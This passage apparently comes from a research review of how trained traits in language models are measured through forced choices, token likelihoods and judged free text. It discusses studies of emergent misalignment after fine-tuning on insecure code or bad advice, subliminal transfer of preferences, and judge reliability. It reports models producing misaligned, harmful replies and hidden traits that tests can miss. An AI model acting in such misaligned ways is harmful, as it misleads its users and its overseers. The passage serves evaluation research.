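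Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training can teach a model a style of answering without teaching it to understand what is safe. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the models had trained on the test questions, so their 100% in free text reflects memorised answers rather than a disposition. The choice test was also strict, since a model passed a question only if it chose the safe reply in every position. With two orders, a model that chose at random would pass 25% of the questions, and one that always gave the same letter would pass none. Both models started below 25%, which suggests a tendency to repeat the same letter at least as much as a preference for harmful replies.

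The same study also trained five models on more than 900 other questions in choice format. It then measured the share of questions that each model answered safely in both formats. For ChatGLM2 this share rose by 69.3 percentage points, so the model must have answered at least 69.3% of the choice questions safely after training. The training clearly carried over to new choice questions. It is hard to tell whether it also carried over to free-text answers, because ChatGLM2's were already safe 85.3% of the time before training.

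#### Documents about AI systems

More recently, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found a large transfer from prose to choices, though they added the prose while training models from scratch instead of fine-tuning finished ones. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, and for some of them, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents such as news articles, research papers and film plots. In each document, an AI system faced a high-stakes situation and took either an aligned or a misaligned action.

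The researchers then gave the models scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned action, and averaged the results over four wordings, each with the two actions in both orders. They had written thousands of matching documents for each of 2,671 questions and none for another 1,503. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
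|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most material about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had nearly as large an effect on questions they didn't cover, so the models had not simply memorised answers. Position lock can't explain the effect either. A model that gives the same letter in both orders chooses the misaligned action half the time, so a model that chooses it 9% of the time can be locked on at most 18% of the questions. The increase from 45% to 51% is much weaker evidence. Both figures are close to the 50% that a fully locked model would score, so a stronger bias towards one letter could have caused the change.

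Two features of the training probably helped the trait appear in multiple-choice answers. The documents already described an AI system choosing between two actions and gave its reasons for rejecting one of them. Tice and colleagues also added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to the training text to teach the models the format.

The effect survived later training as a chat assistant. With a system prompt that asked for good behaviour, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. In the variant closest to fine-tuning, the researchers added the documents only in a final stage of one billion tokens, half of which repeated earlier training text. After chat training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, only slightly more than the 13.2% for a model that had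 seen such documents throughout training.

#### Character descriptions and bets

Dhoot and colleagues also trained their character models on prose and used lists only in the test. On the bets with listed options, the Gemma models almost matched their teacher, the frozen copy with the character description in its prompt. The Qwen models improved much less.

The teachers help explain the weak Qwen result. With the description in the prompt, all four models took the cautious option about equally often, so the bets could measure caution in Qwen. The models could also still answer multiple-choice questions after training, since their average accuracy on a corrected version of the MMLU exam stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the starting model's.

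The best Qwen versions took the cautious action in 90% and 95% of cases when the bets came in other formats, more often than their teachers did. The listed bets may therefore have hidden part of the effect, although the character may also be weaker in Qwen. Checking whether the listed bets hid part of the effect would require the starting models' scores in those other formats.

Training length also matters. The Gemma models changed little over the first few million tokens and then improved sharply. A researcher who tested an early checkpoint with forced-choice questions could have concluded that the trait would not transfer.

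The training was also closer to the test than the prompts suggest. The character description that guided the teacher told it to list each option, work out its value and choose the highest, so the students may have learned some of this procedure. But if closeness to the test format had been the main influence, adding worked bets to the description, such as the sure 40 dollars against the coin flip, should have raised the score, and it usually lowered it. Rewriting the character's rules as statements about what kind of agent it is raised the score on all four models.

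#### When training on prose removes the letters

Wigbels and colleagues expected their training to make answers by letter unusable. They trained their models to predict running text from web pages, which can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, such as a request to reply with A, B, C or D, unless the training also includes more general data. They therefore scored every model, including the starting model, by the wording of the options. The results on their control questions justified this choice, since the trained models scored at chance by letter but not by wording.

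Another test used no question or answer options and measured how well a model predicted text it hadn't seen. Each model predicted its own person's unseen pages better than other people's, by 0.107 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability), so the training had left information specific to that person in the weights.

Training on the trace did not make the models answer like the person. On questions that the person had got wrong, the average probability of the person's answer fell from 0.274 to 0.230 after training. The readout may still be valid, since Wigbels and colleagues tentatively suggest that people visit pages without retaining what is on them, in which case training on those pages would give a model information the person lacks. The result does show that a change in how a model predicts prose need not appear in its choices, even when the readout avoids answer letters.

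### Trained in prose or code, tested in prose

Format can matter even when there is no list of answers to choose from. Researchers first found emergent misalignment by training models on insecure code and then asking them open questions in English. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later trained models on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, which produced more misalignment. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the new training data were much closer to the test, because both consisted of people asking in English what they should do. On this view, the trait had spread across topics but only within the narrow format of requests for advice.

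Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested the objection by changing the format of the training data while keeping the content. In one data set, a user asks what kind of music the model likes, and the model says it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the model's favourite kind of music, and the function returns the same sentence. They also rewrote bad medical advice as code, and turned insecure code into requests for programming advice.

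They then asked each model the eight open questions from the original work on emergent misalignment and measured the share of replies that a judge found both coherent and misaligned. Changing the format of the training data from advice to code lowered this share for every model and data set they tested, by 52.5% on average. They conclude that training data written as advice produce much more misalignment than the same content written as code. On this prose test alone, the code-trained models would look considerably safer, although they were trained on the same content.

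#### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues explain the result by how close a test question is to the training data. Before fine-tuning, they ran the starting model on the training prompts and on 822 user requests, and recorded its internal activity partway through the network. They measured each request's distance as one minus the cosine similarity between its activity and the average activity for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, a judge scored how harmful each reply was.

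Requests closer to the training data drew more harmful replies. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and data set, compared with −0.07 for the models before this training. The correlation is for groups of up to 20 requests, at the network layer where it was strongest, so distance predicts the harmfulness of a single reply less well.

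The study did not include forced-choice questions, but its results suggest that a model trained on bad advice would show less misalignment on them than on open questions. For the three sets of bad advice, requests that left the model more freedom tended to be closer to the training data. A request to output only a certain letter, or only yes or no, scores zero on the study's scale of freedom, so a forced choice should be far from that data.

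Small changes to the prompt can also have large effects. The researchers added random tokens to the end of the eight open questions in 200 different ways. The average harmfulness of the replies to a question varied by 51.5 to 74.1 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. Adding a list of options and an instruction to reply with a letter could therefore also change a fine-tuned model's answers considerably, whatever the options say.

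#### The same content inside the model

The format also affects what changes inside the model. Earlier work found that models trained on different harmful data share a "misalignment direction", a pattern of internal activity. Adding it makes misaligned replies more likely, and removing it makes them less likely. In a Qwen model, Li and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.80 between the directions for bad medical advice and for odd tastes in ordinary conversation. The similarity was only 0.46 between the directions for the medical advice and for the same advice written as code.

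An intervention on another model, Olmo, confirmed that the directions are not interchangeable. After Olmo was trained on bad medical advice, 4.48% of its replies were misaligned. Removing this version's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. Insecure code differs from medical advice in content as well as format, so the medical comparison is better evidence about format alone.

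### Three explanations for a missing trait

When a trained trait fails to appear in a new format, the model may have learned it only as part of the format it was trained in. The budget task supports this explanation, since the choice-trained models reproduced their template where it didn't fit. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model on the same content, one through choices and one through prose, then give both copies both tests. Scores can only be compared within a test, because log-odds and a judge's scores are on different scales. If the choice-trained copy shows more of the trait on choices and the prose-trained copy shows more in prose, the trait is at least partly tied to its format. If one copy shows more of the trait on both tests, its training was more effective overall.

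Li and colleagues trained models in two formats but tested them in only one, so they can't fully determine whether code is a weaker way to teach misalignment in general or whether the code-trained models are just as misaligned when they write code.

A second explanation is that the effect depends on how closely the test resembles the training data, and format is only one part of that resemblance. If so, the trait should also fade in the original format once the topic is remote enough. Researchers can check this by first using the starting model to measure each question's distance from the training data, then varying topic and format separately. If questions at the same distance show the same effect in both formats, the results give no reason to think format plays a special role. The unmatched questions in *Alignment Pretraining* are a partial check, because they kept the same format while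 their content moved away from the documents. The effect of the documents about aligned AI hardly faded, but the small effect of those about misaligned AI disappeared.

The third explanation is that fine-tuning has changed the model's ability to answer with a letter. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format*, describe this problem in models still in training, especially small ones that have not learned to follow instructions. Many of them can pick out the text of the right answer but fail to produce its label. Researchers can test for this by asking neutral questions with known answers before and after fine-tuning, and scoring the model both by letter and by wording. A drop in the letter score alone means that the model can no longer answer reliably by letter, as happened in the work of Wigbels and colleagues. This explanation cannot account for the results with insecure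 code and bad advice, because those models answered in free text.

As a remedy, Bunn and colleagues propose briefly fine-tuning the model on other multiple-choice questions before testing it. This improved its ability to answer such questions on all but one of their test sets. They were measuring knowledge, and the remedy is riskier for a trait because the extra training could weaken the trait or teach the model new habits. For instance, Tam and colleagues' model learned to handle "none of the above" and then apparently chose it too often. A researcher who uses the remedy would have to give the starting model and the control fine-tune the same extra training, then check in free text that the trait is still there.

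## Can a forced choice detect a trait that free text misses?

A readout limited to two answers can detect a shift that would rarely show up in free text. The best evidence comes from models trained to prefer one animal to another, where the relative likelihood of the two names shifted reliably but the animals the models chose hardly changed. However, the readout that detected this shift did not show the models a list of options, and the readout that listed options was too unreliable to use on individual training runs. All the studies in this section tested trained models, except the one on flattering self-descriptions.

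### Why a choice between two answers needs fewer samples

A model might answer "sloth" in 0.1% of its replies when asked for its favourite animal. If training raises this to 0.2% while "lemur" stays at 0.1%, the sloth's share of these two answers rises from 50% to 67%.

The number of answers a researcher needs from each model depends on the shares before and after training, $p_1$ and $p_2$. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, it is roughly

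$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

With free text, the test needs about 23,500 answers per model, of which only about 24 would be "sloth" before training and 47 after it. If the model has to choose between the two animals, about 133 answers are enough. Keeping only the free answers that name either animal would not reduce the number needed in the same way. Before training, only one reply in 500 names either, so collecting 133 of them would take about 66,500 replies.

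Needing fewer answers therefore depends on making the model choose, and it assumes that the shift carries over from one format to the other. If only half of the increase in log-odds carries over, the sloth's share rises to 59% and the researcher needs about 525 answers per model. If none of it carries over, the forced choice won't detect the trait, however many answers the researcher collects. A strong bias towards one letter would also increase the number of answers needed.

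The calculation also assumes that training doesn't change the rate of the rival answer, "lemur". If training had halved that rate and left the rate of "sloth" unchanged, the share of "sloth" would still have risen to 67%.

A researcher with access to token probabilities may not need a list of options. They can read the probabilities of "sloth" and "lemur" at the start of a free reply without sampling, which makes even an increase from 0.1% to 0.2% easy to see.

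### One-word questions about favourite animals

Most research on subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that do not mention it, has found effects large enough to see in sampled answers. The original study by Alex Cloud and colleagues used 50 questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word". These questions fall between forced choice and free text because they restrict the form of the answer but don't list options. Models trained on number sequences from a model that favored owls named owls 48 percentage points more often than before that training.

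Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, used the same 50 questions on GPT-4.1 nano. They prompted a copy of the model to love a particular animal, had it paraphrase unrelated sentences, and trained the model on those paraphrases. They trained a control model on paraphrases from a copy without that prompt. Each model answered every question 200 times, giving 10,000 answers per model. Compared with the control, preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points and preference for eagles by 11.1.

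The sample-size calculation leaves out variation between questions, which can matter for the smaller effects. Increases of 2.6 points for elephants and 2.1 for wolves were statistically significant, but a larger increase of 3.6 points for owls was not ($p = 0.131$). If all 10,000 answers had been independent, 3.6 points would have been at least five standard errors. Gisler and colleagues instead tested whether the difference held across the 50 questions, and for owls it evidently varied a lot between them. More questions might have helped, but more answers to the same questions would hardly have done so. The figures of 23,500 and 133 are a best case for both formats because they apply to a single question.

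van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number-sequence experiment and added actors and politicians. Their most extreme example is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control fine-tune. They report this as a log-odds ratio of about 8.6 and warn that the measure depends heavily on how rare the answer was to begin with. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and one from 33% to 50% both double the odds, but the first changes one answer in a thousand and the second changes one in six.

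The one-word format also revealed a change that a fixed list would have hidden. After Qwen had learned an animal preference, only about 50% of its replies were valid one-word answers, compared with about 99% for the starting model and the control. Most of the invalid replies were not refusals, and in some Qwen talked about its preference instead of naming an animal. With politicians, Qwen refused about 20% to 25% of the time before training, and training made it less likely to refuse.

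Another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. Van der Weijden and colleagues collected 5,000 answers per condition, which by the formula above is enough to detect a rise from 0.1% to about 0.37%, but not to 0.2%. Ministral could therefore have acquired a weak preference detectable only in its token probabilities.

### Adding distractors to the list

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) turned the one-word questions into multiple choice. A judge prompted to love cats, lions or pandas scored number sequences written by Qwen 2.5 7B, and the researchers trained Qwen on the judge's preferences. They then asked Qwen to choose its favourite animal from the three target animals and two distractors, phoenix and penguin. They read the probability of each answer letter and rescaled the five probabilities to sum to one.

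They give three reasons for adding distractors: a model needs a clearer preference for its choice to stand out, spurious signals have less influence, and the score is less likely to start near its maximum. Distractors also help show whether the sloth gained only because the model's preference for the lemur fell. In that case, the sloth gains on the lemur but not on the other animals.

For each target, Magistrali and colleagues trained one model to favour the sequences the judge preferred and a "swapped" model to favour those it rejected. They report a win rate, the share of questions on which one model gives the target a higher probability than another model does. This measure is very sensitive but ignores the size of the difference. With lions as the target, training on the preferred sequences alone gave a win rate of 98% against the control. Training that also used the rejected sequences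 gave 96%, although it shifted the average preference nearly five times as far.

The swapped models also revealed an apparent effect that the judge's preference had not caused. In a variant where the judge chose between two sequences by giving a letter, the normally trained model beat the control on 82% of the questions about cats, but the swapped model beat the control on all of them. Something other than the love of cats must have raised the score. Without the swapped model, the 82% would have looked like a successful transfer.

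### A shift in likelihood without a change in choices

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* looked for much weaker effects. Its two student models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, eight for each prompt. The judge was the student's starting model, given a preference for one animal by either a prompt or fine-tuning. It scored each list by how likely it would have been to write that list, and training made the lists with above-average scores more likely. The rules for the lists excluded the names of the animals.

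The researchers trained the students in pairs. Both runs in a pair started from the same weights and used the same prompts, but the first had a judge that preferred, say, sloths and the second a judge that preferred lemurs. The researchers measured a preference margin $B$, the log-likelihood of the first animal's name minus that of the second, averaged over 40 combinations of a question and the beginning of an answer. The effect after 80 training steps is half the difference between the changes in the two runs:

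$$S = \frac{\Delta B_{\text{first judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{second judge}}}{2}$$

In Llama students that wrote numbers for prompted judges, the sloth–lemur margin fell by 0.59 under the sloth-loving judge and by 0.77 under the lemur-loving judge. The sloth-loving judge had therefore slowed a decline that affected both students, and $S$ was 0.09. Without the lemur-loving run for comparison, the fall of 0.59 would have suggested that the sloth-loving judge had made its student prefer lemurs. Across the study, the movement that both runs shared varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the effect of the trait.

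The design has 48 cells, one for each combination of two students, two kinds of list, two ways of giving the judge its preference and six pairs of animals. Two cells were dropped because too few of the students' lists followed the rules. Of the remaining 46, 17 showed an effect at a false-discovery rate of 5%, meaning about 5% of such findings should be false positives. An eighteenth narrowly missed this threshold. The average $S$ in these 18 cells was 0.035, so the odds of one name over the other differed by only about 7% between the paired runs ($e^{2S} \approx 1.07$).

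A difference this small would be very hard to find by sampling. In an evenly balanced forced choice, it would move the share from 50% to 51.7%, and detecting that would take about 12,800 answers per model. If the animal appeared in 0.1% of free answers, detecting the difference would take about three million. Reading the likelihoods removes this sampling noise but not the differences between training runs. A typical pair of runs deviated from its cell's average by about 0.03, nearly as much as the effect, so a single pair is very weak evidence. Every established result is based on at least 16 pairs.

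An intervention suggests that the judges' preferences caused these small shifts. In two cells, the researchers scored every list with both judges and trained the students only on the average score. The effect disappeared. $S$ fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one cell and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other, although training changed the students about as much overall as before.

#### Did the choices change?

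The researchers also sampled answers to questions that named both animals. They counted only replies that began with one of the names, and again took half the difference between the two runs. The table compares the results with $S/4$, the approximate change expected if the whole shift carried over to evenly balanced questions. The expected change is smaller on questions where a model already leans strongly to one side. All six rows come from Llama students with an established effect.

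| Animals | Judge's preference | Lists | $S$ | Expected change in choices | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otter–beaver | Fine-tuned | Syllables | 0.026 | 0.7 points | 0.09 points |
| Shrew–cuttlefish | Fine-tuned | Syllables | 0.022 | 0.5 points | 0.07 points |
| Sloth–lemur | Fine-tuned | Syllables | 0.082 | 2.0 points | 0.15 points |
| Warbler–slug | Fine-tuned | Syllables | 0.055 | 1.4 points | 0.17 points |
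| Sloth–lemur | Prompt | Numbers | 0.060 | 1.5 points | 0.10 points |
| Warbler–slug | Prompt | Numbers | 0.030 | 0.7 points | 0.47 points |

In the first five rows, the choices barely changed. Of the 12 cells in which the researchers sampled answers, only two showed what they count as an effect in the judge's direction. One is the last row of the table, and the other is a Qwen cell whose shift in likelihood was not established. Neither remains significant after correcting for the 12 tests.

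In these results, the assumption behind the sample-size example fails in most of the sampled cells. A choice between the two named animals would have shown much less of the effect than the likelihoods did.

Part of the explanation is that a model can write the same answer in several forms. The preference margin scored the name inside a prepared sentence, but a direct answer usually begins with the capitalised singular, such as "Sloth". In the warbler–slug row with numbers, the shift also appeared in the capitalised singular but reversed in the plural. In the corresponding sloth–lemur row, the capitalised form did not move towards the sloth, and the lowercase form moved strongly towards the lemur.

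#### Why the researchers dropped the forced choice

The forced-choice log-odds often changed sign when the two names swapped places, so the researchers did not use them for individual pairs of runs. The effect is only 0.035, so even a small error in averaging out this order bias matters. For example, a bias that adds 4.0 to the log-odds in one order and subtracts 3.9 in the other would leave 0.05 after averaging, which is larger than the effect.

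In 25 cells, the average log-likelihood of the names also fell by 0.45 to 5.9, making them 1.6 to 365 times less likely. The invented example of a created effect involved a similar loss of option mass. Here the judge was nearly a copy of the student, so it gave higher scores to text that the student was already likely to produce, and replies rarely begin with an animal's name.

Sampled answers could also be miscounted, because between 22% and 25% of the starting models' answers were refusals that named both animals. A program that recorded the first name it found would have counted these refusals as choices. In an elephant–tiger cell, training changed which animal the model mentioned first but not its share of direct answers, so the program would have reported a preference that did not exist.

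#### Judges that like rudeness

For 12 further cells, the researchers gave the judge a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and the paired judge a preference for polite, gentle or neutral ones. They trained 40 pairs of runs per cell. This time they used the forced choice for individual pairs, but only at points in training where both orders gave the same sign.

At the end of training, the preference margin had moved in the judge's direction in four cells and in the opposite direction in two. In three Qwen cells, the forced-choice likelihoods also implied a change of at most one percentage point in how the student would describe itself. The researchers conclude that undesirable dispositions can reach a student's answers. However, the questions were about the student's own manner, such as its style when replying, so the result shows a slight change in self-description rather than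 ruder replies.

The readouts could also differ in direction. When Qwen wrote numbers for the judge that favored rudeness, the preference margin ended up closer to "polite", although the forced-choice and open-question likelihoods both moved towards "rude" at some point during the same training.

### Fixed replies from misaligned models

Haseeb and Tahir trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and free text would have revealed the effects. These models can be used to test whether the likelihood of fixed answers is a good guide when a trait is already obvious. The test uses the readout described earlier, which compares the per-token likelihoods of a misaligned and an aligned reply to the same prompt.

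| Measurement | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the misaligned reply, 50 pairs | 0.448 | 0.470 | 0.412 |
| Shift towards the misaligned reply, 10 other pairs | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.290 |
| Misaligned free text, 168 prompts | 26.8% | 34.5% | 27.3% |
| Margin without subtracting the starting model, 9 prompts | −0.009 | 0.013 | −0.022 |
| Misaligned free text, the same 9 prompts | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |

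In the first three rows, all three models moved towards the misaligned replies and wrote misaligned text. On the last nine prompts, the average margin was almost exactly zero, but the models still wrote misaligned replies 39% to 51% of the time. The near-zero margin therefore did not mean that they had no misaligned tendency.

The two rows are consistent because the margin compares only two specific replies out of the many a model could write. The average also obscures wide variation between prompts, with the medical model's margins ranging from −0.33 to 0.62.

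The size of a shift also can't be converted into a rate of misaligned replies. For two 100-token replies, a shift of 0.47 per token would multiply the odds between them by about $10^{20}$, but the financial model still mostly wrote replies that the judge did not count as misaligned.

Changes in the margin were more informative than its level. Haseeb and Tahir identified five attention heads in each model that seemed to contribute to misalignment, three of them shared by all the models. Replacing the output of all five heads with that of the starting model reduced misaligned free text by 16 percentage points in the medical model, 38 in the financial model and 31 in the sports model. Replacing only the three shared heads lowered the margins by 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10, respectively. Both measures therefore fell, and the models ranked in the same order by size of the drop, although the interventions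 were not identical.

The medical model wrote all the fixed replies, aligned and misaligned, and the researchers then selected the pairs. This could have favoured that model, because it is likely to assign higher probability to its own phrasing. However, the financial model's shift was slightly larger, and any such advantage would partly cancel in the subtraction because one model wrote both replies. The missing control comparison is a more serious problem. The researchers trained a model on harmless medical advice and measured its margin on ten pairs (−0.151), but they do not report its shift from the starting model. Some of the 0.29 shift on those pairs could therefore come from training on advice of any kind.

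### Options that are equally flattering

A forced choice may also reveal a trait that a model hides by making itself look good. A model that rates statements about itself one at a time can give the flattering answer to each, but it can't do that when it has to choose between two equally flattering statements.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested this on nine ordinary models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Two language models first rated the social desirability of 98 statements from a "Big Five" personality questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 9. The study then formed 30 pairs of statements about different traits, with desirability ratings that differed within each pair by 0.03 on average and by at most 0.18. The nine models rated each pair on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right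 much more accurate", so their answers also showed how strongly they preferred a statement.

Each model played 50 invented people whose personality scores the researchers knew. It answered as each person twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. For each trait, the researchers divided the average change between the two conditions by its standard deviation across the 50 people. With ordinary ratings, all the models shifted strongly towards desirable answers. The matched pairs reduced this shift considerably and still largely recovered the personalities the models had been told to play. The recovery matters because a format that made every answer random would also have removed the shift. The resulting loss of accuracy varied by model.

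Okada and colleagues warn against just counting the chosen statements. Every choice in favour of one trait is a choice against another, so the counts always add up to the same total. If fine-tuning made a model more outgoing and changed nothing else, its count for at least one other trait would have to fall, falsely suggesting that fine-tuning had weakened that trait. They instead estimated each trait with a statistical model in which a choice depends on the difference in appeal between the two statements.

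The experiment compared two questionnaire formats with each other, not with free text, and it used prompts rather than training to create the personalities. The method could help detect a fine-tuned taste for risk by pairing a statement about gambling with an equally desirable one about something else. It would be less suitable for broad misalignment, because misaligned statements are undesirable almost by definition, and matching statements on desirability could remove the difference the researcher wants to measure.

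### When does a small shift count as a disposition?

On one view, having a disposition means being more likely to give certain answers, so a model can acquire one without any visible change in a sample of its answers. A model that names the sloth in 0.2% of conversations instead of 0.1% will do so 1,000 more times in a million conversations. If the rare answer were dangerous advice, that increase would still matter even if a 200-question test had missed it.

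A small shift can also grow with further training. Magistrali and colleagues repeated their procedure on the models they had already trained. The gap between the normal and swapped models grew by 42% to 65% when they trained only on the sequences, but it shrank for all three animals when the training also contrasted preferred and rejected sequences.

The opposing view is that a disposition has to appear in what a model says or does. On this view, a 7% difference in the odds of two names inside a prepared sentence is evidence about how training works, but not yet a preference for an animal. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* uses "transfer" for a change in the preference margin and "behaviour" for a change in the student's answers.

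Whether a shift counts as a disposition should depend more on how widely it holds than on its size. If the odds of "sloth" rose by 7% in every wording of the question and every form of the answer, the model would have a weak but real disposition. A much larger shift that vanished when the name was capitalized would mostly be specific to one sentence. The animal preferences persisted on average over 40 combinations of question and answer, which supports calling them dispositions. But different forms of the same name often moved in opposite directions, so "a trained shift in likelihood" is a more accurate description for most of these models.

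## How reliable is the free-text measurement?

A free-text score is usually good enough to detect a large effect and to rank models, but the percentage means little outside the study that produced it. The score depends on a judge and on several decisions by the researcher, which can change the reported rate severalfold. Free text still seems the natural standard for checking a forced choice, because it is closer to what users see. The results below come from fine-tuned models, except those on matching prose to answer options and on risk-taking tasks.

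### From one reply to a rate

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, applied the usual procedure for emergent misalignment to models trained on harmless but unusual data. One version of Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 5,000 conversations that expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. They asked it the usual eight open questions 150 times each, for a total of 1,200 replies.

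Suppose the model is asked what it would do as ruler of the world and replies that it would abolish elections so that experts could govern. The judge, GPT-4o mini, receives the question and reply twice, and scores the reply from 0 to 100, first for coherence and then for alignment with human values. Instead of giving an alignment score, it can label the reply as a refusal or as unrelated computer code.

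The researchers calculate a reply's scores by averaging the numbers among the judge's 20 most likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge gives the reply an alignment score of 20 with probability 0.35, 30 with probability 0.45 and 40 with probability 0.20, the average is 28.5. A reply counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is above 50, so this one counts if its coherence is high enough. It would not count if the researchers used the judge's most likely alignment score, which is 30.

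The judge's score is therefore also a forced-choice readout, with numbers as the options, and its option mass can be low. Domingues and colleagues guard against this in EMERGE by excluding any reply for which the judge puts less than a quarter of its probability on a number or a refusal.

### Which replies count

In the experiment on unpopular tastes, 918 of the model's 1,200 replies were coherent, and 54 of those were misaligned. Gupta and colleagues report this as 5.88% of the coherent replies, which is 4.5% of all replies. Another version of the model, trained on harmless questions and answers about animal waste and similar subjects, gave 1,039 coherent replies, 47 of them misaligned, which is 4.52% of the coherent replies and 3.9% of all replies. Dividing by all replies shrinks the gap between the two models by more than half, because the model with unpopular tastes gave more incoherent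 replies.

Dropping incoherent replies resembles option masking. If all 282 incoherent replies in the first experiment had expressed misaligned views, the true rate would have been 28%. To estimate how often users would receive a coherent, misaligned reply, researchers should divide the number of such replies by the number of all replies. Dividing by only the coherent replies shows how often the model is misaligned when its replies are coherent, but that rate can rise just because training has made more of the harmless replies incoherent.

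Refusals create a similar choice. In this invented example, a model gives 100 coherent replies before fine-tuning and 100 after it:

| | Refusals | Misaligned replies | Share of all coherent replies | Share of replies that are not refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40 | 12 | 12% | 20% |
| After fine-tuning | 0 | 20 | 20% | 20% |

The same replies show either a clear rise in misalignment or none, depending on whether the denominator includes refusals. Fine-tuning has stopped the model from refusing, but its answers are no more likely to be misaligned than before. Domingues and colleagues decide whether to include refusals based on the behaviour they are measuring. For requests for dangerous information, they count a refusal as a good outcome. For behaviours such as hallucination, where the judge compares the reply with a reference answer, they leave refusals out because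 there is nothing to compare.

### Judges and thresholds

Gupta and colleagues also scored the same replies in several ways. The table shows the misalignment rates for the two harmless data sets, with scores exactly on a threshold either left out or counted.

| Judge and type of score | Unusual tastes, left out | Unusual tastes, counted | Animal waste, left out | Animal waste, counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
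| GPT-4o mini, likeliest number | 3.72% | 9.62% | 3.15% | 6.78% |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted average | 5.88% | 5.88% | 4.52% | 4.52% |
| GPT-5 mini, single number | 8.02% | 12.87% | 5.18% | 7.18% |

Different methods of scoring the same replies change the rate for unusual tastes by a factor of more than three. Much of the variation depends on whether replies that score exactly 30 are counted. In a model trained on legal data, counting them raised the rate from 26.87% to 42.00%. A weighted average avoids this jump because it is rarely exactly 30, but it requires token probabilities, which GPT-5 mini's interface did not provide. The model with unusual tastes has the higher rate under every method, so the ranking does not depend on the method, although the size of the gap does.

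The blog post *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* (2026) reports a larger discrepancy for a published model trained on risky financial advice. The original researchers had reported a rate of about 21.5%, using a version of GPT-4o as the judge. That version was no longer available to the blogger, who generated 400 new replies, scored them with a later version, and got a rate of 9.85%. The new replies could explain part of that drop, but the rate also varied between judges scoring the same 400 replies. It was 5.75% with GPT-OSS, an open-weight model, and 0.5% with Llama-3.1-8B.

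A hand check of 100 replies, chosen to include many disagreements between judges, suggested that Llama-3.1-8B missed nearly all the misaligned replies. The later GPT-4o missed some but was usually right about those it flagged. The check used one annotator and one fine-tuned model, so it is weak evidence about which judge's rate is closest to the truth, but it shows that a rate from one judge can't serve as a baseline for a rate from another.

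The instructions to the judge may also raise the measured rate of misalignment. In the usual alignment prompt, the researcher begins by expressing worry that the model might be harmful, and tells the judge to give a number when unsure so as not to miss harmful cases. These instructions make more sense for finding examples of misalignment than for estimating how common it is.

### Matching prose to answer options

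To compare free text directly with a forced choice, a researcher may need to decide which option a written reply matches. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested how well programs do this. They gave exam questions to eight ordinary models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and had people identify the chosen option in 1,000 replies. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

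When the prompt prescribed an answer format, the best program, a language model trained for the task, agreed with the human readers at a kappa of 0.984. Its kappa fell to 0.958 without a prescribed format and to 0.897 when the tested models reasoned before answering. A set of text patterns scored lower in all three conditions (0.979, 0.907 and 0.843). Human readers still agreed with each other at 0.970 on the reasoned replies, so most of the errors came from the programs rather than from ambiguous text.

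Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026) found that simple pattern matching beat their fine-tuned classifiers on questionnaires originally meant for people (*An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*). Free text about attitudes to risk is probably harder to match to an answer option than replies to questions that list the options, because the model may never have seen the options and may recommend something that fits none of them.

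### Eight behaviours instead of one rate

Many studies of emergent misalignment rely on about 50 questions, and some on fewer than ten. Sampling more replies to the same few questions does little to show whether the effect extends to other questions, as with the favourite-animal questions. EMERGE has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each of eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, deception, discrimination, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

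Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 data sets known to cause emergent misalignment, which gave 104 fine-tuned models. They left out test items on the subject of the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice gets no score for giving more of it. For 12 of the data sets, they trained control fine-tunes on the same prompts with good answers. If a behaviour's rate is $r$ before training and $r'$ after it, they report the change as a share of the largest possible increase:

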